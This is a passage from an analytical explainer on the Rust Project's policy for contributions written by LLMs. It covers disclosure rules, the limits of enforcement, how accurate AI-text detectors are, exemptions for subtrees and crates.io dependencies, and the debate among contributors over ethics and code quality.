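It also doesn't specify how much of a PR an LLM must have written for the PR to count. An author who accepts a single word from an LLM's autocompletion has to tick the same box as Ana. If reviewers label all of these PRs `ai-assisted`, the share could pass half even though LLMs wrote only a small part of the code. Authors who hide their LLM use would lower the measured share. The policy strongly suggests automating the circuit breaker to avoid inconsistent enforcement and resentment, but a program would have to rely on these same labels.

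### What the experiment is supposed to find out

The five conditions are meant to be temporary. The Rust Project wants to use what it learns from them to write a later policy, and it hopes to find out three things:

- whether contributors use LLMs for anything interesting or useful
- whether they learn from the work
- whether they come back with more PRs

The last two follow from Nelson's complaint that a polished PR is no longer evidence that its author understands the code or will keep contributing. Mentoring authors like Ana is a good use of Ben's time if they come back and need less help each time.

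Repeat contributions are the easiest of these to measure, by counting authors with a second labeled PR. But this count would miss an author who used an LLM for the first PR and wrote the next one alone, which may be the best outcome. Learning is much harder to assess. A reviewer could compare how well an author answers questions on an early PR and a later one, but the ban on discussing effort in the private channel could make it awkward to share such observations there.

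The results will also be hard to interpret. Because of the conditions, the experiment will mostly attract people willing to find a reviewer, write thorough tests and explain their code. If their PRs turn out well, this will be good evidence that careful contributors can use LLMs, but weak evidence about what would happen without the conditions. If there are very few PRs, it could be because LLMs aren't much use for this work, authors found the rules too tiresome, or hardly any reviewers volunteered. The policy sets no end date for the experiment and doesn't define success.

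The project doesn't appear to have published any results, including figures for labeled PRs, merges or repeat contributors. There also seems to be no report that the circuit breaker has ever stopped a merge. The Rust Project's update of 31 August listed Nelson's announcement among recent news but included no data. In the discussion thread, one participant told a critic of the policy that "explicit experiments" were under way and would help to refine it, but gave no details. Anyone can search GitHub for PRs with the `ai-assisted` label, but only members of the organization can read the channel where the project collects its observations.

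## How can the rules work if violations cannot be proved?

A contributor who copies a function from an LLM and ticks the box saying they didn't use one will usually get away with it. The Rust Project concedes near the top of its policy that "many clauses in this policy are unenforceable". Nelson repeated this in the announcement and added, "This is not a bug." Yet one of the policy's stated goals is to be "enforceable and easy to moderate".

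The explanation is that the rules are mainly supposed to take away an excuse. Before August 2026, contributors could say they hadn't known anyone minded, and often this was true. The new argument runs as follows:

1. Authors have a clear duty to disclose, and the pull request template reminds each of them of it.
2. An author who knows this and still hides an LLM's part in the work is lying.
3. Moderators can treat undisclosed LLM output as a violation without first working out what the author was thinking.
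4. They consider intent only when they decide how to respond.

The policy calls this removing "plausible deniability". Suppose two contributors submit functions without disclosing that an LLM wrote them, one because they misread the template and the other to avoid the stricter rules. Both have broken the same rule, and a reviewer may close both PRs. A moderator would probably explain the rule to the first contributor and warn the second.

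### The comparison with money laundering

For the reasoning behind this, the policy links to Patrick McKenzie's essay about banks, *Money laundering and AML compliance* (AML means anti-money laundering). Governments require banks to look for suspicious payments but don't expect them to catch every criminal. Part of the purpose is to make criminals commit further offenses when they use a bank. In the United States, for example, banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Someone who deposits $15,000 as $9,000 and then $6,000 to avoid the report has committed a crime called structuring, even if they earned the money legally.

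A companion essay, Bits about Money's *KYC and AML beyond the acronyms*, explains that criminals who need a bank account have to lie about themselves, and that the bank keeps their answers for years. Prosecutors who would struggle to prove a complicated fraud can often prove that the suspect lied to the bank.

A ticked box on GitHub is also a lasting written statement, but it is much harder to prove false. Prosecutors can check a customer's answers against invoices, other accounts and witnesses. To show that a contributor lied, Rust's moderators have to show that an LLM wrote the code, which they usually can't. Occasionally an author leaves a coding tool's signature in a commit or later admits using such a tool, and then can't plead ignorance. Otherwise, the rule depends on people being reluctant to lie in writing.

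McKenzie also describes how such rules can harm innocent people. A bank in Japan refused to let an immigrant send about $600 to a cousin in Africa for tuition unless he provided supporting documents. The customer accused the staff of racial profiling and raised his voice. McKenzie thinks the customer was right, and that the bank very likely filed a suspicious activity report on him anyway. Many banks will close a customer's account after two such reports. McKenzie finds it "very persuasive" that anti-laundering rules burden honest customers far more than their results justify.

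### Who has to do what

Rust's policy avoids some of this by not asking reviewers to "play detective". Authors are responsible for disclosure, and reviewers with doubts should take them to the moderators privately.

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| The author deleted the template's question about LLMs without answering it | The reviewer may close the PR |
| The PR is "obviously" LLM-written, but the author disclosed nothing | The reviewer may close it but doesn't have to |
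| The author denies using an LLM, and the reviewer still has doubts | The reviewer reports the PR privately to the moderators |
| Minor violation | The reviewer explains what the author must change before a review |
| Major violation, or a PR that takes far more from reviewers than it gives | The reviewer closes the PR or issue |
| Deliberate lie about LLM use | The moderators give a warning, and may ban the author for repeated lies |

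Only lying carries a fixed penalty, the same as for violations of the project's Code of Conduct. Reviewers and moderators decide how to handle other violations. Someone who openly posts LLM-written documentation breaks a ban but will probably just have to rewrite it, while someone who hides a machine translation that the policy would have allowed risks a formal warning.

The moderators want to hear even about cases that turn out to be harmless, and a report to them is not meant as a punishment. This should make it easier for reviewers to ask for a second opinion without accusing anyone.

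The policy also forbids harassing people for using LLMs, even in ways that it bans. A reviewer can close a PR or refuse to look at it, but must treat its author with respect. Some projects deliberately do the opposite. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) quotes the policy of Ghostty, a terminal program, which puts people who submit bad AI contributions on a public "denouncement list" that other projects can use.

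The ready-made closing message that the Rust Project gives reviewers fits badly with its preference for private reports, because it accuses the author publicly. It begins, "This PR appears to be LLM-generated without disclosing use of an LLM". The policy allows reviewers to point out a clear violation, but the guide's "obvious" signs aren't conclusive. For example, a careful newcomer might list the exact tests they ran, or forget to update a PR description after changing the code. The message invites the author to open other PRs that follow the policy, which doesn't help someone who already followed it.

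Still, the Rust project requires more than suspicion. By contrast, Deno, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, rejects PRs on suspicion of undisclosed AI use, according to Hora and colleagues.

### What a disclosure should contain

The Rust Project asks authors to disclose the extent and purpose of their LLM use. Its developer guide gives two examples of bad disclosure: the line "Generated with Claude Code" with a robot emoji, and an automatic "Co-Authored-By" line with the model's name and version. A reviewer can learn from these which product the author used, but not whether the LLM corrected a typo or designed the whole change.

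In one of the good examples, the author wrote three commits by hand after studying performance data, then had an LLM review them. The LLM found a field that was no longer needed, and the author removed it by hand. In the other, an LLM diagnosed why a web server's cache wasn't working, searched the project's history to find out why someone had added the faulty setting, and fixed it. A reviewer who reads the second disclosure knows to check the diagnosis as well as the code, because both came from the LLM.

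The first example goes further than the policy, which doesn't require authors to disclose that an LLM privately reviewed their work. Authors must write the disclosure themselves, though an LLM may check it.

Projects differ in what they require contributors to disclose. Hora and colleagues examined 281 AI policies, of which 48.8% require disclosure. Of the specific requirements they found, 46% were for a description of how the contributor used AI, 33% for the tool's name and 13% for the extent of its use. The Linux kernel recently stopped requiring model names to "avoid free advertising to proprietary software companies". Rust chose to leave out the name, which makes it harder to do the search by model that walterhpearce wanted.

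### "Style is not evidence"

The policy warns that suspicions of LLM writing fall most often on "over-explainers", neurodivergent contributors and those whose first language isn't English. Reviewers therefore shouldn't treat a contributor's style as proof.

Some people are very good at recognizing LLM text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had readers judge 300 nonfiction articles, half of them written by LLMs. The majority vote of five readers who often used LLMs for writing was wrong on only one article, even though some of the LLM articles had been reworked to avoid detection. Four people with little such experience judged a smaller set. They wrongly flagged about half of the human articles, close to random guessing, but rated their confidence at 4 out of 5.

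However, a reviewer on GitHub usually decides alone, and even the experts were less reliable individually than as a group. One missed about 40% of the LLM articles, and another wrongly flagged 12% of the human ones. The human articles came from publications such as the *New York Times*, so the results are weak evidence about short comments by people writing in a second language. The results also suggest that Rust reviewers who avoid LLMs may be among the worst at spotting LLM-generated text.

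Detection software doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Style as a Confound* (2026), Park, Jeong and Kim ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. Six detectors flagged more than 85% of the manuscripts as AI, and four flagged fewer than 1%. After a native-speaking editor corrected the manuscripts, some detectors rated them more likely to be AI-written and others less likely. Binoculars flagged almost none of the manuscripts, but it missed at least a third of the LLM-written articles in Russell and colleagues' test. In that same test, Pangram, a commercial detector, caught 98% of the LLM-written articles and wrongly flagged 2% of the human-written ones.

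Earlier research had found that AI detectors were biased against non-native writers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test in which seven detectors misclassified more than half of a set of English-exam essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but hardly any essays by American eighth graders. When ChatGPT improved the exam essays' vocabulary, the detectors flagged fewer of them, so a writer could use AI to avoid a false accusation.

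The evidence about neurodivergent writers is weaker. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from autism forums and general forums. A detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. The difference is small, and the detector dates from 2019. Neither this study nor those on non-native writers measured whom human reviewers accuse.

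Code gives reviewers different clues. *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (Nirob, 2026) tested detectors on 600,000 code samples. Given one random human sample and one random machine sample, the best detector would rank the machine's as more suspicious 99.5% of the time. But a PR often mixes lines by a person and an LLM, and a contributor can disguise the LLM's work. *Droid* (2025) criticized earlier research for neglecting disguised code, and *AICD Bench* (2026) tests detectors on both mixed and disguised code. LLMs are bad at detecting LLM-written code, at least among beginners' exercises. In *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026), they gave students' code average AI-likelihood scores of 59.5 and 73.1 in two exercises, while most LLM-written answers averaged between 80 and 91.

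Even a very accurate detector would falsely accuse some contributors if Rust used it on every PR. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 authors hide LLM-written code, and a detector catches 97% of them but wrongly flags 3% of the rest. It would flag 97 authors who hid LLM use and 27 who did not, so more than a fifth of the accusations would be false.

### Disclosure in practice

Raskin and colleagues, whose counts of slop PRs appeared earlier, also recorded whether the contributors had disclosed their use of AI. Only 13.9% had done so from the start. Another 1.6% disclosed it after a maintainer asked, and the remaining 84.5% never did.

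The study suggests that the people who cause reviewers the most trouble, whom a disclosure rule most needs to reach, rarely disclose that they used an LLM. It doesn't show that 85% of people who use LLMs hide it, because the sample contains only PRs that maintainers had already flagged as slop. That leaves out careful contributors whose disclosed work went through normal review. Many of the flagged contributors may also never have seen a disclosure rule.

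The maintainers' reasons are an example of enforcement without an agreed standard of evidence. They gave no reason in 439 cases, though most of these came from two repositories. In 117 cases, their only reason was that the PR looked AI-generated. They cited a violation of the project's AI policy in 141 cases and a direct trace of AI, such as a signed commit, in seven.

Only 4.1% of the authors protested. Raskin and colleagues take this as some reassurance that maintainers rarely flagged human work by mistake. But a newcomer whose PR is closed within hours, without an explanation, may leave without protesting. From Rust's closing message, authors at least learn which rule they supposedly broke and where to ask about it.

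There is some evidence that rules make people more open about using AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues that found more disclosure in repositories with an AI policy. This is a correlation, and disclosure can remain rare even where projects ask for it. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) covers eight scientific Python projects whose PR templates request disclosure. In the median project, 4.56% of PRs from 2026 contained a disclosure. The share of AI-assisted PRs was probably higher, but nobody knows by how much.

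### Do honest contributors pay for the liars?

Authors who disclose LLM-written code in rust-lang/rust have to meet all the conditions of the experiment, which they could avoid by lying and submitting the code as an ordinary contribution. The rules therefore put the most work on honest authors, who need the least oversight, and give everyone else a reason to hide their use of LLMs.

Disclosure may also damage an author's reputation. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reported less initial trust in AI-authored PRs. But in *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed code samples with randomly assigned labels, and they rated the code and its author about the same whether or not the label mentioned AI. Almost 98% of them generated code with AI themselves, and some may not have noticed the label.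 Butler and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment at a Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. Reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves accounted for that result. Rust has both reviewers who use AI and reviewers who don't, so the reception will probably depend on who reads the disclosure, though those who dislike LLM-written code can decline to review it.

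The policy responds to the problem of liars with a phrase from another McKenzie essay: "The optimal amount of fraud is not zero." The essay, *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, gives the example of an online shop that could stop nearly all credit card fraud by meeting every customer in person, but would also lose most of its honest customers. Rust could likewise demand recordings of contributors at work or run a detector on every PR, but this would drive away volunteers who had done nothing wrong.

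Lying also gains the author less than it might seem, because the PR still has to pass ordinary review. The reviewer may ask questions that the author can't answer without understanding the code. If the author can answer them and the tests are good, the project has lost its chance to decide whether it wanted LLM-written code, but it has avoided much of the harm that Nelson described.

This reply is weakest for changes that affect soundness. McKenzie argues that the right amount of fraud depends on what each case costs. A streaming service can tolerate a lot of it, while a shop that sells expensive electronics may hold a new customer's first order until it has spoken to them. An undisclosed LLM-written change to the trait system is closer to the second case, because a single mistake could affect programs around the world. A contributor who hides their LLM use skips the conversation with a reviewer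 beforehand, which leaves only ordinary review by someone who doesn't know the code deserves extra suspicion.

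## Does the policy cover submodules, subtrees and crates.io dependencies?

The Rust Project's policy exempts submodules, subtrees and crates.io dependencies, along with every other repository in the rust-lang organization. All of them can set their own rules. Submodules, subtrees and crates.io dependencies are the three main ways that code from elsewhere becomes part of rust-lang/rust, and everyone who installs Rust receives some of that code.

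### How outside code gets in

The Rust project uses separate repositories to develop several of its tools, including Clippy, rust-analyzer and Miri, which can detect undefined behavior in Rust programs by running them. *How Josh helps Rust manage code across multiple repositories* (Beránek and Jung, 2026) attributes this to rust-lang/rust's size, its slow CI, and procedures that suit the compiler team. A team with its own repository gets faster tests and can organize reviews as it likes. It can also let a new maintainer merge changes to one tool instead of "all of Rust". But the tools still have to be combined in rust-lang/rust, because its CI produces the versions that programmers download.

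*Using external repositories*, a page of the Rust compiler's developer guide, recommends a different method for each kind of code. Libraries that other programmers might also use should be crates.io dependencies, which Cargo, Rust's package manager, downloads when someone builds the compiler. The guide's example is rustc-rayon, which helps the compiler do several things at once.

The guide recommends submodules for tools that don't depend on the compiler's internals. A submodule is a pointer to one fixed commit in another repository. Cargo and LLVM are both submodules. A PR to rust-lang/rust can move the pointer to a newer commit, but it can't edit the code in the other repository. So when a compiler change breaks a tool, someone has to merge the change, repair the tool in its own repository, and then open another PR to move the pointer. The tool may not work in the meantime. Rust used to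 keep Clippy and Miri as submodules, and Beránek and Jung called the experience "extremely poor".

A subtree avoids the problem by putting a full copy of the tool, including its history, into rust-lang/rust. A single PR can then change the compiler and repair the tool. But people now edit two copies, so maintainers have to synchronize them in both directions. A "pull" carries changes from rust-lang/rust to the tool's repository, and a "push" carries them the other way. Either way, the changes arrive as a PR, and someone may first have to resolve conflicts by hand. Clippy's maintainers synchronize the copies every two weeks unless something is urgent.

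Git, the version control system behind GitHub, has a command for this, but the standard version was far too slow for a repository this large. Even with a faster, modified version, Miri's synchronization hadn't finished after many hours. The project now uses Josh, a tool that can quickly extract part of a repository's history and fit it back in. In several of the tools' repositories, an automatic job regularly performs the pull, opens the PR and alerts the team on Zulip if someone needs to step in.

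An earlier version of the Rust Project's guide lists ten subtrees, some of which aren't developer tools. For example, stdarch is the part of the standard library that gives programs access to processor-specific instructions, and compiler-builtins supplies basic operations that some processors lack. The compiler's developer guide is also a subtree, so the ban on LLM-written documentation doesn't cover it, including its advice about LLM-written code.

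### One patch, two repositories

Suppose rust-analyzer displays the wrong type for an expression, and a contributor has an LLM write a fix. They can send it to rust-analyzer's repository without first finding a volunteer reviewer, but under rust-analyzer's policy they should disclose the LLM and explain the change in their own words. Because the fix affects how rust-analyzer works out types, they must also cite the rustc code it follows. The maintainers consider it almost impossible to get this kind of analysis right without doing what rustc does.

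They would refuse the patch if an autonomous agent had opened the PR, or if the patch fixed an easy issue they had written instructions for.

The contributor could instead make the same edit to the copy of rust-analyzer in rust-lang/rust. The exemption for subtrees suggests that rust-analyzer's rules still apply to the code, so the contributor would not need a reviewer's agreement in advance or the thorough tests that the experiment requires.

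This reading isn't certain, because the PR is in rust-lang/rust and its author sees the usual template with two checkboxes about LLM use. The policy doesn't make clear whether a reviewer should add the `ai-assisted` label or whether the PR counts toward the circuit breaker. This uncertainty matters less for the PR description and comments, since both sets of rules require people to write these themselves. A reviewer would probably send the author to rust-analyzer's repository anyway, where the Rust Project's guide asks people to submit tool-only changes.

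The guide makes an exception for changes that involve both the compiler and a tool, and these are harder to classify. Suppose someone rewrites an internal compiler function by hand, which breaks Miri, and has an LLM repair Miri in the same PR. The compiler change falls under the rust-lang/rust policy. The repair seems to fall under Miri's *Contribution Guide*, which allows LLM-written code in a PR only if a Miri maintainer has already agreed to mentor the author. Miri has no exception for trivial changes, so under a strict reading the author would need a mentor even if the LLM only updated a function name. Making the repair by hand would be simpler.

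The policy doesn't mention PRs that sync code into rust-lang/rust from projects such as rust-analyzer, but it presumably doesn't apply to them. A sync from rust-analyzer may contain many commits, some of them LLM-written. If that made the whole PR LLM-created, its author would need a volunteer reviewer and might have to write new tests for code that rust-analyzer's maintainers had already accepted. The exemption would then have very little effect.

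The policy's wording is also ambiguous about Miri, but the better reading is that Miri's own rules apply. The policy applies only when both the team and the repository are covered, and it explicitly excludes subtrees. The ambiguity arises because the policy binds the ratifying teams "and their subteams", and an earlier copy of Miri's guide lists its team under the compiler team, which ratified the policy.

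### Code that the policy would refuse

As a result, code that the policy would keep out of rust-lang/rust can still ship with Rust. An outside contributor may not submit an LLM-written change to soundness-critical code in the standard library, but if the same person sends an equally risky change to stdarch and its maintainers accept it, the next push brings it into the standard library. LLVM lets contributors use any tools they like, as long as a person reviews the output before asking others to review it. An LLM-written mistake in LLVM could make rustc generate faulty machine code. It is unclear how much LLM-written code reaches Rust in these ways.

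In the policy's pull request, jyn514 said subtrees were left out because they didn't have the same moderation problems, so covering them was less urgent. jyn514 also saw good reasons for teams' policies to differ. The compiler, for example, has to meet a much higher standard of correctness than Clippy. A programmer can ignore a mistaken warning from Clippy but may never notice that the compiler has translated a program wrongly.

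The exemption also lets teams run their own reviews, which is why they have separate repositories. Rust has no authority over outside projects. If it refused LLM-written code from LLVM, it would have to find out which changes an LLM had written, then either maintain a version of LLVM without them or stay on an old version and miss later bug fixes.

The comparison with Clippy doesn't apply well to stdarch or LLVM, where a mistake can do as much damage as one in the trait system. Someone who installs Rust also can't easily tell which rules applied to which part. jyn514 acknowledged that a project-wide policy would let people know the rules everywhere and make it easier to move a tool into rust-lang/rust later.

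A contributor could also get around the policy by publishing LLM-written code as a package on crates.io, then writing a short PR by hand that makes the compiler depend on it. A reviewer could still reject the dependency as unnecessary or badly written, but the policy wouldn't require them to, even if they knew an LLM had written the whole package.

The exemption is easiest to defend if the policy's main purpose is to protect reviewers' time, because other people have usually reviewed the code before it reaches rust-lang/rust. It is harder to defend if the purpose is to prevent soundness bugs. Rust's own tests still run on the combined code, but they can't be relied on to catch them.

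### The language team and the names of lints

Some work in rust-lang/rust itself is also exempt, because neither the language team nor the edition team ratified the policy. (Editions are versions of the language that programmers choose between.) The exemption covers proposals to the language team, the issues that track that team's work, language documentation and the style guide.

The policy also exempts stabilization reports, in which contributors argue to the language team that an experimental feature is ready for permanent use. A contributor could post an LLM-written report without breaking this policy, though the language team could still refuse to read it. The ban on LLM-written comments would still apply to a comment about how the compiler implements the feature.

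The policy can cover some parts of a lint, a check that warns about questionable code, and exempt others. Programmers turn off the compiler's `unused_variables` lint by writing `#[allow(unused_variables)]` in their own source code, so the lint's name is in effect part of the language. The policy exempts lint names but covers lint messages. Someone who adds a new lint may let an LLM choose the name but must write the warning themselves, and they have to follow the rules of the experiment if an LLM writes the code that detects the problem. If the warning quotes the language documentation, the quoted words are also exempt.

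### Rules in other parts of Rust

Nelson noted that Rust teams had written LLM policies before this one. The policies that teams have written or proposed for themselves differ most on what an author must do before submitting LLM-written code.

| Repository | LLM-written code | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| rust-analyzer | Allowed if the author can explain it | Requested |
| Miri | Allowed only if a maintainer has agreed to mentor the author | Required |
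| Clippy | Same rules as rust-lang/rust | Required |
| crates.io (proposed) | Allowed if the author can explain it | Appreciated but not required |

The Clippy team chose not to use the exemption for subtrees. Under Clippy's *LLM Usage*, later changes to the rust-lang/rust policy apply automatically, so the five ratifying teams can change Clippy's rules without a separate vote by the Clippy team. The team has not yet defined which parts of Clippy are "critical". The definition in the rust-lang/rust policy concerns soundness and would exclude very little of Clippy, because Clippy checks programs but doesn't compile them.

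The crates.io proposal covers the software that runs the registry, not the packages people publish there. On 21 May, Turbo87 (2026) suggested in *Add AI tools policy* that the team adopt the rules of CPython, the main implementation of Python, with one sentence removed. Turbo87 offered to align them with a project-wide policy if Rust adopted one. clarfonthey, who had proposed such a policy earlier that month, recommended making disclosure a firm rule but not punishing people who forget. It is unclear whether the team adopted the proposal.

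Other repositories may have no LLM rules of their own. Nelson still wants a project-wide policy to cover them, along with chats, forums and public communications.

The Rust Foundation's separate *Internal AI Usage Policy* (2026), in effect since 4 May, applies to employees, contractors and others who act on the Foundation's behalf, and explicitly excludes contributors to the Rust project. Staff may use AI for code and documentation if a person reviews the result, and are generally free not to use it. They should disclose AI use when it has substantially shaped their work, but not when it has only helped with editing.

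Staff must also respect the AI policies of any community they contribute to. A Foundation employee may use an LLM to draft documentation for the Foundation, but must personally write any documentation for Rust's standard library.

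## What did Rust contributors argue for and against the policy?

Some critics of the policy wanted Rust to keep LLMs out as far as possible because of the harm they attribute to them, while others wanted the project to judge LLM-written code like any other code. Much of the debate mixed up the questions of whether the code is good, whether its author understands it, and whether reviewers have time for it. Better models mainly affect code quality, and the moral objections don't depend on any of the three questions.

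### RFC 3959, the stricter proposal

clarfonthey's RFC 3959 would cover RFCs, chat messages and blog posts as well as Rust's repositories. Blog posts were a sore point. In March 2026 a project member had retracted a post on Rust's official blog after explaining that an LLM had written the first draft, and the moderators then halted discussion of it for more than two weeks.

The first version of the RFC allowed LLM-written work if contributors disclosed it. On 14 May clarfonthey announced a stricter version that bans all nontrivial LLM use. The main reason was news that xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis now supplied computing power for Claude Code, a coding agent. In the text submitted to the Rust Project (2026), clarfonthey wrote that 35 gas turbines, installed there without a permit and next to a historically Black community, had raised nitrogen dioxide in the surrounding air by at least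 79%.

| | Adopted policy | RFC 3959 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | rust-lang/rust | The whole organization |
| Non-trivial LLM-written code | Allowed under the conditions of the experiment | Banned |
| Trivial changes | Allowed with disclosure | Allowed without disclosure |
| Studying an LLM's solution, then writing your own | No disclosure | The author must explain how they kept the two apart |
| Review bots | Allowed if a maintainer approves | Banned if they post without supervision |
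| Instruction files for coding agents | Allowed if they add no new rules for people | Kept out of repositories |
| Penalty for disclosed violations | Reviewers and moderators decide | Normally only rejection of the contribution |

The RFC is more lenient about trivial use, which it defines as use in which the LLM makes no creative decisions. This covers spell-checking, transcribed speech and some repetitive code. clarfonthey kept the definition vague on purpose, because a checklist always leaves gaps that people can exploit. Nelson's policy instead lists particular cases, which gives contributors clearer answers but leads to some odd requirements, such as having to disclose that an LLM corrected one misspelled word.

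The two proposals were not entirely opposed. clarfonthey wrote that teams could adopt narrower policies first, and that getting one out immediately was "still a net benefit". On 11 June Oli Scherer announced that the Leadership Council was taking the RFC off its list because there was nothing concrete to discuss. Supporters could nominate it again once the teams had settled the policy for rust-lang/rust. The RFC was still open the next day, but it is unclear what has happened to it since.

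### The moral and environmental objections

clarfonthey's reasons begin with how companies build and run LLMs. They train them on text and code that they took without permission, and data workers in Kenya have filtered some of that text for less than $2 an hour. The data centers burn fossil fuels. They also use so many memory chips that a 64-gigabyte memory kit rose from about $200 in November 2024 to nearly $950 in May 2026. People who pay for LLMs fund more of this, and other projects look to Rust for an example. clarfonthey concluded that Rust should therefore reduce LLM use as far as it can.

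clarfonthey compared AI spending with the Rust Foundation's 2025 income of $5.1 million to show how much money is involved. Some employers reportedly give each developer an AI budget as large as a salary. Even at $30,000 a year, 170 such budgets would equal the Foundation's income.

The comparison doesn't show that Rust's rules could redirect the money. Those developers mostly use LLMs for their employers' code, and a rule for contributors to Rust wouldn't change their budgets. The direct effect on emissions would also be tiny, so the argument depends on Rust's influence as an example. In the views that nikomatsakis collected in February, the contributor fee1-dead suggested that even adding an AGENTS.md file could lead people to think AI "isn't so bad after all". This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it.

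David Wood, a co-lead of the compiler team, shared some of the ethical concerns but didn't want the project to take a position on them. Wood thought reasonable people would disagree, and that each official stance leads some contributors to decide that Rust isn't for them, without the project noticing. Marco Ieni of the infrastructure team compared using LLMs to using a car or air conditioning, and sometimes used LLMs to reduce how much cloud computing the project uses.

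Cyborus04, who has contributed to the standard library, rejected this kind of tolerance, arguing that if LLMs harm people, a project that lets individuals choose whether to use them treats the harm as acceptable. Cyborus04 said this would hold even if LLMs outperformed all human programmers combined. Rules about tests and disclosure don't address this objection either.

The adopted policy is closer to Wood's view. Opponents of LLMs don't have to review LLM-written code, but they can't stop a willing colleague from merging it. The environmental objection is a weak argument for a ban in one repository, because the ban would save so little energy. It is a much stronger reason for someone to refuse to take part, since a person can reasonably avoid contributing to a harm they can't prevent.

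Under clarfonthey's RFC, olivia-fl, who had made minor contributions to Rust, wrote that they didn't plan to make more because the project appeared to support LLMs, but would reconsider if the RFC passed. Several others agreed, including people who had never contributed but had been thinking about it. These commenters chose to join a discussion of a strict policy, so their comments don't show how many people share their view. jyn514 had predicted that attempting a total ban would drive many people out, while Scherer guessed in February that Rust would lose more people by supporting AI.

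### "Judge the code, not the coder"

The most forceful objection to the policy came from a contributor who had worked on Rust since before version 1.0 and had written over 100 PRs. In *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, they argued that the project should judge contributions on their merits. They said they always submitted their best work, and that LLMs now helped them do better work than before. They objected that the policy created a "presumption of inferiority", and that their request for a review had ended up in #llm-mentoring although they didn't need mentoring. They called this "extremely patronizing, bordering on insulting".

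The person who replied was sympathetic. They pointed out that people who wanted nothing to do with LLMs had also had a bad year, and that the contributor had managed without LLMs for a decade. They asked the contributor not to use LLMs to create code while the project worked out its rules, and mentioned the experiments and a future survey. But the contributor's ability to write code by hand shows only that they can follow the rules, which doesn't answer the objection that the rules are unfair. The request was also stricter than the policy, which allows the contributor to submit LLM-written code if they find a willing reviewer.

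In February, Nicholas Nethercote had predicted in the collection by nikomatsakis that "Judge the code, not the coder" would become a common argument. He thought it was a poor one because an open-source project is also a community of people who are committed to the program and share an understanding of it, and a stranger who submits a correct LLM-written patch adds nothing to that community or its understanding. Nadrieril, another member of the compiler team, similarly wrote that merging such a PR gives the project working code but not a contributor who will come back, learn and pass on what they know.

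This works well against drive-by patches but badly against someone who has contributed for more than ten years. Nelson openly holds LLM-written changes to a higher bar, mainly because a polished PR no longer shows that its author understands it. But a long-time contributor's hundred earlier PRs are good evidence of whether they understand their changes, and the project has no such evidence about a stranger.

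Rust could have made its rules depend on an author's record. Scherer thought team members could use AI because they had already earned trust, but wanted new contributions to be obviously free of it. The crates.io team member Turbo87 described AI as a multiplier that lets people produce more of what they already produced, whether good work or garbage. If Turbo87 is right, a uniform rule restricts the people who would benefit most. jyn514 rejected separate standards for members, so treating newcomers fairly also means restricting experienced contributors.

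The objection is strongest against the channel's name and the need to find a volunteer before opening a PR. It is weaker against the rules on tests and understanding, which someone who already works carefully should be able to meet.

### Is the code good?

Rust's contributors already disagreed about this in February. TC, a member of the language team and the Leadership Council, wrote in nikomatsakis's collection that the best models had become "too good to ignore" within two or three months. Before that, TC wrote, finding and fixing their mistakes had usually taken longer than doing the work by hand. TC stressed that users still had to set up the task carefully and check the results.

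The same month, Nethercote reviewed a project that the latest models had written, and wouldn't have approved it. Nethercote found it reasonable in small pieces but strange as a whole, because the style kept changing, things appeared in an odd order, and the many README files repeated one another.

Tratt (2026) described much the same pattern in *Local Reasoning for Global Properties*. LLMs often write high-quality functions but struggle when the code depends on understanding the whole program. One symptom is unnecessary checks. If a function checks whether a list is empty when it never can be, the next programmer may conclude that it sometimes is and write more code to handle that case.

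These are individual impressions, and companies have since reported large projects. In September, Toub (2026) described in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* how GitHub used its own coding agent to move the agent's underlying software to Rust, producing 800,000 lines of production code. GitHub sells Copilot and so has an interest in reporting success, but the code is in use. Peters (2026) reported in *If It Compiles, the Agent Got It Right* that the company Prime Intellect had agents rewrite its coding tool in Rust, which cut its start-up time from 736 to 52 milliseconds. But start-up time is weak evidence of how easy the new code is to maintain.

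Rust may help LLMs write good code. Matsakis (2026), in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, called the language a "really good fit" for work with agents, but expected humans to keep a role in programming. According to Peters, Matsakis attributes much of this fit to Rust's type system and wants to build on the saying "if it compiles, it works". The compiler often reports an agent's mistakes, so the agent can try again before a person sees the code.

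This helps much less when the agent is changing the compiler. Suppose an LLM writes an optimization that swaps the numbers in a subtraction. The code is valid Rust, so it compiles, but the new compiler then calculates 3 − 5 when a program contains 5 − 3. Tests would soon catch an error this crude, but not necessarily one that appears only with a rare combination of features. scottmcm of the compiler and language teams warned in February that it is "incredibly easy" to write such code in MIR optimizations. So an LLM's success with ordinary Rust programs is only weak evidence of how well it would handle the riskiest parts of rust-lang/rust.

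scottmcm didn't trust LLMs there until Rust had something like Alive2, a tool that checks whether LLVM's optimizations preserve a program's meaning. Recent progress in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show what a program can and can't do, makes this more realistic. In October, Anthropic (2026), in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, reported a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases it first fixed bugs that it had found. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, had earlier taken 20 person-years.

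This is strong evidence that LLMs can do more than produce plausible code. It also undermines a technical argument in clarfonthey's RFC that LLMs can't reason and work mainly by brute force. A proof covers every input within its stated limits, not just the inputs someone chose to test.

### Could a proof replace understanding?

One of the October results proves that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't prove that the library calculates the right answers, or that it is safe with larger inputs or in multithreaded programs.

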